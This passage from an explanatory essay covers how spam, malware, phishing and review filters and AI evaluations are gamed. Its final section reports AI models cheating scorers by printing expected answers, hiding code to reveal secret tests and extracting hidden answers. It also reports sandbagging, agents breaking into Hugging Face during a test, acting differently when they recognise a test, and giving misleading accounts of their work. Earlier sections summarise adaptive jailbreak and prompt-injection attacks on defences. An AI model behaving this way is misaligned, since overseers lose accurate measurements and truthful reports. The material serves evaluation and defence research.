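An operator can also slow attackers down by limiting their queries. Lowd and Meek's First-N attack needed 3,083 test emails against naive Bayes. Under a cap of 100 a day per account, an attacker with one account would need 31 days to send that many, but an attacker with 31 accounts could do it in a day. The cap's effect therefore depends on how well the operator can stop people from opening many accounts.

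Delaying verdicts slows some searches much more than others. An opponent who looks for a threshold by repeatedly halving an interval needs each verdict before choosing the next query, so ten steps with a one-day delay take ten days. But a spammer who already has a message that the filter only just blocks can test thousands of words at the same time and get all the results after one day. Honest senders also find out later that the filter has blocked them.

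An operator can look for queries that seem designed to map the filter, rather than limit everyone. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) point out in *When Not to Classify* that random queries are easy to spot because they look nothing like real items. They tested detection on an attack that is harder to spot, which starts from 150 real images of handwritten digits and alters them slightly in each round to train a surrogate. Their detector checks whether the network's internal activity fits the digit it predicted or fits another digit better, then combines the results for a batch of images.

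Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random batch of attack queries looks more suspicious than a random batch of ordinary images. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When averaging over a batch, the AUC rose with batch size but levelled off at about 0.95. It worked better to split each batch into groups of five and raise an alarm if any group looked suspicious.

Wang and colleagues conclude that they can detect the attack before it becomes effective, but they report results only from the fourth of six stages onwards. By then, the surrogate was 69% accurate and attacks based on it succeeded 80% of the time. Each test batch also contained either only attack queries or only ordinary images. An attacker who spread queries over many accounts, or mixed them with ordinary images, would be harder to detect.

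### A filter that spammers are allowed to read

*Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2018) claims that DETER, its filter for fake product reviews, "can be released to the spammer without security concern". DETER scores a product's reviews together for each week or month, using signals such as the number of reviews, the jump in the average rating and the spread of ratings.

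Manheim advises designers to try "pre-gaming", or imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it. Ge and colleagues automated this step. Their program, EMERAL, plans fake-review campaigns that raise a product's rating while keeping chosen signals within a normal range. It produced nine types of campaign, each avoiding a different set of signals, and the researchers trained their detector, DETER, on all nine.

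The researchers argue that DETER monitors too many signals for a spammer to avoid them all and still profit. In their simulations, campaigns that also kept the ratings looking normal had to include some negative reviews and did little to help the product. The table gives DETER's AUC on 383 Amazon products and 327 Yelp restaurants.

| Campaigns in the test | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of all nine types | 0.93 | 0.80 |
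| Half of the dominant type, half of the others | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Only the dominant type | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| The five types that keep ratings looking normal (each tested separately) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.95–0.98 |

The dominant type of campaign limits the number of reviews, the jump in the average rating and how far the rating departs from its forecast. Ge and colleagues consider it the rational choice for a spammer. DETER does worst against this type, even though the training data included it, and best against the campaigns that benefit spammers least. On Yelp, DETER rates an ordinary period as more suspicious than one with a campaign of the dominant type 29% of the time.

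Even the high figures may overstate DETER's performance. The researchers labelled a period as clean if EMERAL had tried to plan a campaign for it and failed. DETER may therefore have learned partly to recognise periods that are easy to attack.

More importantly, all the campaigns in the tests came from EMERAL, which doesn't use DETER's weights. A spammer who had read them would know that DETER gives little weight to departures from the forecast, so he could let that signal rise and try to keep the more heavily weighted ones low. Ge and colleagues assert that no spammer could do better against DETER by changing strategy, but they didn't test a campaign designed to minimise its score. Their results support training on many kinds of attack, but not publishing the trained filter.

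### Giving reasons without giving weights

Some designers can't keep their rules entirely secret. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people a right to know why a lender refused them credit. The lender's statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The lender can't just say that the applicant's credit score was too low.

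A lender can give reasons without revealing its weights, which may limit how much the reasons help people game its rules. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and it can't leave out a principal one.

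An opponent who receives a single notice learns that a signal counts, which he could often have guessed. The same information may be more useful to an honest applicant who can't risk experimenting, but it doesn't solve her whole problem. A seller who knows that her score matters but believes the threshold is 69 when it is 70 will still stop one point short. Opponents could also still train a surrogate model on many such notices.

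The conflict is smaller for filters whose opponents never deserve to pass. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons for removing their content, but exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much of what people call spam. Platforms still have to decide what the exemption covers, and an honest user whose post is mistaken for spam may never learn why the platform removed it.

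## Testing a filter against an opponent who adapts

Ge and colleagues tested DETER, their filter for fake reviews, on campaigns that a program generated without using the filter's weights, so the campaigns were not tailored to those weights. Many published accuracy figures have the same weakness. A designer usually collects harmful and honest items, trains a filter on some and measures its accuracy on the rest. The people who made the harmful items had never seen the filter, so they had no reason to change the signals it scores.

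Accuracy on a fixed test set can be a fair estimate of how well a filter will work on its first day, but it poorly predicts how well the filter will work once opponents respond. In tests by Dalvi and colleagues, for example, an ordinary spam filter blocked most of the recorded spam, but none of it after a simulated spammer added words. To measure that drop, testers need an adaptive attack, which they design against the particular defence after seeing how it works.

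### Adaptive tests of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, with small alterations that make a classifier misclassify it. By 2017 several research groups had built detectors to catch such images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against opponents with different amounts of knowledge. One opponent didn't know there was a detector, another knew its type and how its designers had trained it but had no access to it, and the best-informed had the detector itself.

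Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against the opponent who was unaware of them. Against the fully informed opponent, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the opponent didn't know about it. When the opponent designed his alterations to evade it, all of them succeeded, and he had to change the images only about 10% more.

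A poor adaptive attack can make a weak defence look strong. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious attack on a detector often made it seem much more robust than it was. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

By 2020 adaptive testing had become standard, but designers were not very good at it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated because testers have to tailor the attack to each defence.

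### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to fixed tests. They reused lists of known attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. The attacks were jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer prohibits. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that it acts against its user's wishes.

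In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences with automated attacks adapted to each one and a contest for more than 500 human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Two defences that add reminders or markers to the model's input, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

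Four of the defences were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The automated attacker had access to each filter's verdict and its confidence score, though an operator could withhold the score. But many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter could not have blocked them without also blocking many more legitimate texts.

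Another defence, MELON, relies on a step that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the step secret helped only a little.

On a selection of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human testers collectively succeeded every time. A designer who relies only on automated tests will therefore miss some weaknesses. A typical person may not have done better than the program, though, because one success among hundreds of people was enough.

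Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, since they followed a different test procedure for each one. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether attackers could break a defence, not how much computing power they would need. The defences date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates don't apply to newer ones.

### Training on the future

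Training a filter only on items older than those in the test can make the test more realistic, even without an adaptive opponent. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for two well-known Android malware filters, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

Researchers commonly test such filters by cross-validation. They shuffle the apps, divide them into ten parts, train the filter on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating until each part has been tested. A filter may therefore be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so the training data will probably include a relative of almost every malicious app in the test. In real use, new families keep appearing that were not in the training data.

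The table shows the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of blocked items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the filter blocks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Honest and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
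| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third row, a filter can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. If the harmless apps are newer, for example, they may use Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

The proportion of malware in the test also affects the score. Suppose a filter catches half of all malware and blocks 20 of every 900 honest apps. In a test with 100 malicious and 900 honest apps, it blocks 50 malicious and 20 honest ones, so its precision is 71% and its F1 is 0.59. With 900 malicious and 100 honest apps, it blocks 450 malicious and about 2 honest ones, and its F1 rises to 0.67. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

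Pendlebury and colleagues recommend calculating F1 for each month after training and reporting the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect filter gets 1. This can change which filter looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of three filters, but over the two test years it scored only 0.32 on this measure, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a filter based on deep learning. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning filter in the first few months, so the best choice also depends on how soon the operator can retrain. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that even retrained filters may not perform consistently over time.

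A time-ordered test still doesn't measure how opponents would respond to the filter being tested. Malware authors in 2015 and 2016 had little reason to respond to these research filters, so the fall in scores probably combines ordinary drift with changes they made to get past other filters.

### The case that real attackers keep it simple

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of this research studies attacks that criminals rarely use. A gradient describes how much a classifier's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Attackers can calculate it if they have the classifier or a good substitute, and many research attacks use it to choose what to alter. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents for real gradient-based attacks and found none.

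Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a phishing detector that a security company had in regular use. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The researchers report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, they found simple tricks that had been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces some of their counts from a set of 100 pages, including 20 with cropping, 13 without a visual logo and 8 with background patterns.

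Newer work also suggests that easy changes are enough to evade a filter. According to *TraceScope* (2026), existing detectors that look for company logos caught between 0% and 12% of phishing pages that had no logo, while the paper's own system caught 56%. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against filters that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model and operators don't design these filters for outsiders to query.

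The phishing data come from pages that the detector found doubtful, which is a serious limitation. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector of this type that measures how closely a page resembles a known brand's website. It blocks close imitations, passes pages with little resemblance and sends the cases in between to staff. A page that completely fooled the detector would have passed without reaching staff. The sample therefore leaves out the most successful attacks, which only a random audit of passed pages could find.

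It is also hard to tell intent from a page. A missing logo, for example, may be a deliberate trick or careless work. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge both problems of proof, and their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the ones that work.

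Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger point about how researchers measure the money and effort an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so counting only queries would have missed most of the effort behind their attacks.

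### What a worst-case test can tell a designer

The two sets of results are compatible because Nasr and colleagues tested what a capable attacker could do, while Apruzzese and colleagues looked at what attackers seem to do now.

If testers get 70% of harmful items past a filter at $50 each, an opponent with the same knowledge, skill and money could do at least as well. If they get none through, the result is less informative, because a better team might succeed. Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of this team's methods could be as high as 3%. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can't prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken.

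A worst-case test misleads a designer who treats it as a forecast or uses it alone to compare filters. Suppose two filters each let through 95% of harmful items from opponents who have the weights. Against opponents who only guess, one filter stops 90% and the other 40%. The two filters would score the same on the worst-case test, but the one that stops 90% would be far more useful against the phishers in the company's data. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

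Laboratory results can also exaggerate what outsiders could do to a working system. Researchers have reported attacks on image classifiers that succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well on real cloud services, and attributes the difference to common testing mistakes. Spammers may not learn quickly, or at all, which of the several layers in Facebook's spam defence stopped them.

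Designers shouldn't ignore the worst case just because it is rare today. Phishers have no reason to attempt a sophisticated attack while leaving out a logo is enough to evade the filter, but they may change methods once it isn't. Also, only one skilled person needs to discover a difficult attack if others can copy it. Skylight's researchers had to study Cylance's malware filter to find the strings that got malware past it, but afterwards anyone could have appended those strings to a malicious file.

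### A test protocol for a rental website

A good test therefore covers several kinds of opponent and records how much money and effort each needs to get past the filter. Suppose a website for rental flats receives 100,000 listings a month, of which 2,000 are fakes by scammers who collect deposits for flats they don't own. The site's filter scores the age of the account, the history of the phone number, whether the photos appear elsewhere online, and how the rent compares with similar flats. On last year's listings, it blocked 95% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine ones. The site could test the filter as follows.

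1. State what each opponent knows, how many queries he can make, what changes cost him and what passing is worth. One opponent reads only the site's public help pages and can submit 20 test listings. An informed opponent knows the signals and can submit 500. A fully informed one also has the weights and can submit as many as he likes. New photos cost $15, a clean phone number costs $5, a one-year-old account costs $30 and a five-year-old account costs $80. A fake that passes and convinces renters brings in $200.

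2. Freeze the defence, including the threshold, the limits on new accounts and any checks by staff. If the designers changed the filter halfway through, the results would mix two different filters. If they fix a weakness afterwards, the testers have to adapt again, because the old attacks have become a fixed test set.

3. Let an independent team adapt. The designers should try to break the filter too, since they know it best, but Tramèr and colleagues' results show how much designers can miss. The site pays outsiders a bonus for each success and has them record their hours as well as their queries and expenses.

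4. Check that the altered items still do harm. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a working detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, while most people easily recognised others. The rental site could similarly mix the team's listings with honest ones and ask volunteers which landlords they would pay. If a fake passes because its rent is no longer a bargain, but nobody would send a deposit, it counts as a failure. People should make this judgement, because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can also fool the automated classifiers that researchers use as judges.

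5. Plot success against cost. The table gives invented results for the rental site, as the share of fake listings that pass and still convince renters.

| Spent per listing | Reads the help pages | Knows the signals | Has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $20 (photos, phone number) | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| $50 (also a one-year-old account) | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| $100 (a five-year-old account instead) | 30% | 60% | 85% |

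An unaltered fake earns $10 on average, which is 5% of $200. The opponent who has read only the help pages can't improve on that, because every change costs him more than it brings in. The opponent who knows the signals does best by spending $50, which earns him 0.4 × $200 − $50 = $30 per listing. If he had to spend $5,000 to learn the signals, he would recover it after 250 listings.

With the weights, the best profit is $90 per listing. If reproducing the weights cost $40,000, a scammer would need 500 listings to break even. Someone with one or two fakes wouldn't try, but a group that posts hundreds a month might, and it could sell what it learned to others. If the team had stopped testing at $20 per listing, the site would have missed most of this risk.

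6. Report how many honest items the filter blocks. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. At the current threshold, the rental site wrongly blocks 980 of its 98,000 honest listings a month. Suppose that a stricter threshold would halve every success rate for the opponent who knows the signals. He would then lose $10 on each listing by spending $50, so gaming would no longer pay. If the stricter threshold also blocked 4% of honest listings, however, 3,920 landlords' listings would disappear each month. The site should report the rate separately for new landlords, whose accounts have had no time to age.

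7. Repeat the test after deployment. If monthly random audits find that about 5% of fakes still pass, scammers have probably not adapted yet. If the share climbs towards 40%, they may have learned the signals. The site should also bring the team back whenever it changes the filter or the price of old accounts falls. If a one-year-old account cost $5 instead of $30, the informed opponent would spend $25 instead of $50 to get 40% of his fakes through, and his profit per listing would rise from $30 to $55.

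## Evaluations of AI models that developers or models can study

An evaluation of an AI model works much like a filter. It gives the model a set of tasks, and a scorer turns the answers into a number. People use the number to decide, for example, which model to buy or whether a new one is safe to release. The scorer may be a program that runs tests on code, a person who picks the better of two answers, or another AI model. In each case, the score is based only on signals of ability or good conduct.

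Some of these signals are poor even before anyone games them. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes an example from the developer Anthropic, in which a safety test counts how often a model refuses questions about suicide. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, even though it would fail everyone who needed help.

High scores benefit developers, who want to top the public rankings, and training can also push a model towards whatever raises its score. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score may be advantageous. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns a model could "sandbag" such a test by underperforming, either because people instructed it to or of its own accord.

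### Gaming with and without intent

A developer who submits 20 versions of a model and publishes only the best result is gaming the evaluation deliberately, but training can also inflate a score without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the kinds of attempt that earn a high reward become more common.

Suppose a coding model's honest attempts pass a scorer's tests 20% of the time. In 1 attempt out of 100, the model instead writes a program that only prints the answers the tests expect, which always passes. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average reward, the ratio of these attempts to honest ones grows fivefold every round.

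| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Score | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

The developer may sincerely believe that the model has improved and have nothing to hide, so rules against cherry-picking wouldn't help. The remedy is to fix the scorer, or to check the model with a different one that wasn't used in training. Fixing the scorer doesn't stop a developer from publishing only the best of 20 results. That requires disclosure and limits on testing.

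The two cases are harder to separate when a model's written reasoning refers to the scorer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes models that reason about "what the grader wants" and search for files with names like "grader.py". Whether or not this counts as intent, a model that looks for the scorer can find flaws that never came up in training, so fixing the known ones is not enough.

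### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site estimates each model's score from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

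Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of 2 identical versions scores about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, with four rival models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

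Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replies that the identical models' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. Arena's other objections are stronger. It says the researchers' simulation of much larger gains used an arbitrary spread of scores. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

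Arena itself estimates that a score gains about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14.

New votes remove the luck from the chosen version's score, but not the effect of choosing a version that appeals to Arena's voters. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that depends on whether voters reward what other users need. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge. The researchers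 respond that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for one trained to do well on this kind of prompt.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

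The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address developers choosing the best of dozens of versions. The September 2025 policy from LMArena, as Arena was then called, partly addresses this by marking a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. It still lets developers test several private versions, and only the developer sees the scores of the versions it withdraws. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

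### Judges that accept a colon

Human votes take time to collect, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt, could fool these judges. It had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% against the comparison model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The result is a proof of concept, since no useful model behaves like this, but the researchers warned that a cheat could use a language model to write less obvious responses.

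A year later, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported that AI judges sometimes accepted nearly empty answers even when they had a known solution for comparison. GPT-4o, then a widely used model, accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a model that could solve only 20% of the tasks would earn more reward by typing a colon than by trying to solve them. The researchers trained their own judges, which almost never accepted these answers, but new tricks might still work, as with Cylance's patch.

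Judges in 2026 are better but still have measurable biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight of them. The more accurate judges changed their verdict less often when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, but they still sometimes did. On one dataset, the best judge scored 0.620 on a measure of agreement beyond chance, compared with 0.562 for people. A judge can therefore match human performance on ordinary answers and still favour an answer because it comes first. An evaluator who knows about this bias can cancel it out by randomising the order.

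*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a comparison of model judges with human exam graders, in which only the largest models came reasonably close to the humans and the judges tended to mark leniently. Dutta and Moharir found in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) that judges rarely changed a verdict when asked neutrally to reconsider it, but often reversed it when someone challenged it. Most benchmarks don't let a model argue with its judge, so this weakness matters mainly for evaluations built around a conversation or debate.

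### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make a score hard to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

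METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The time horizon depends on how METR counts these runs. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows its success rate under each method, next to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

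| Treatment of cheating | Success in the toy example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, which assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the model could not have done the task honestly. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it found 11 more answers that one version of the system had reached by unintended means. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the system still got 8 of them right. Discarding the cheating runs instead can make a model look too capable, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.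 In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also noted that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate describes the model in a particular test.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes the most serious incident of this kind, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. It reports that METR concluded the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

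Cheating rates now differ widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which ran 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scorer 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. A low rate may mean that the developer has trained the model not to cheat, or that the model recognises when it is being tested for cheating.

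### When a model recognises the test

One informal experiment suggests that recognising a test can make a model cheat much less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scorer. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

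OpenAI has made a larger comparison between tests and real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models, working as agents, respect warnings they come across, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

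All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much of this drop seems to depend on what they thought was being tested. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injections. The mistake is understandable because a warning in a file looks much like an instruction that someone has planted there, and an agent passes an injection test by ignoring planted instructions.

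Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was a test made no significant difference. Naming the right objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. This is better evidence than the comparison of guesses, because the researchers chose what each model was told. It also fits peralice's result, since the line in that experiment revealed what the benchmark measured. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

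The rate of voiced suspicion is a limited measure because it misses recognition that never appears in the written reasoning. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to detect this from the model's internal activity. The results suggested that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts. That figure depends on whether researchers interpreted the activity correctly, so it can't establish how often the model really recognised a test.

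A model that says "this may be a test" in every test may still not be able to tell tests from real work, because it might say the same thing just as often in real work. To find out, developers have to examine real use too and compare how often the model says it in each setting.

The rate also doesn't show whether recognition changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. The increase in recognition across models is still worrying for evaluators. Anthropic found significantly more voiced recognition in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

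### What developers and models can still learn

An evaluator can try to keep the tasks private to stop developers from training on the answers, but many developers see the questions anyway. Singh and colleagues note that a developer who connects its model to Chatbot Arena through its own servers can record every prompt the model receives. When they increased the number of their own private model versions from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. An evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, which requires a copy of the model.

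Fresh tasks stay useful even if developers have seen the old ones, because nobody can memorise answers to questions that didn't exist during training. However, developers can still train for the type of question, and fresh tasks don't fix a flawed scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found the hidden tests while working on the task, so it needed no advance knowledge.

Using several scorers makes it harder to exploit a flaw in one of them, provided that the others don't share it. Suppose three judges each accept an empty answer 35% of the time. All three accept it only about 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 35% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Three judges built on similar models may therefore add much less protection than a single judge plus a program that runs the code.

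Reading transcripts can uncover cheating that doesn't show in the score, but they include the model's own account of its work, which can be misleading. When peralice first read runs in which an automated grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations made the grader look wrong. But the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model claimed. Training a model to avoid reasoning that reviewers dislike could make its accounts more misleading. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning.

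Checking outcomes that the scorer has no access to is more reliable, for the same reason that SiteAdvisor's robots got better evidence from counting emails than from looking at privacy seals. For a coding model, this might mean checking whether its program works on a real customer's data a month later. In the training example, such a check would have shown that the model solved only 3% of its tasks, regardless of its score.

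For conduct, the equivalent is real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a way to approximate it before release by testing how a new model would respond in real conversations, without identifying details. OpenAI warns that even these simulations can look artificial if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, according to Infobae. Because a setup that seems real to one model may not seem real to the next, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and audits that search for failures. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records, Infobae reports.

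Outside evaluators make it harder for a developer to choose which results the public sees, but their independence depends on the contract. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. California passed two laws in September 2026 to set standards for evaluators and create a register of them. The legislator behind both bills notes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). TRUSTe was in a similar position when it sold seals to the websites it certified.

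Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than outsiders. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests on site, which allows them to examine how the tests are scored as well as the results. OpenAI has signed similar agreements with three other organisations, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of its chief executive's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

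### The case against secret tests

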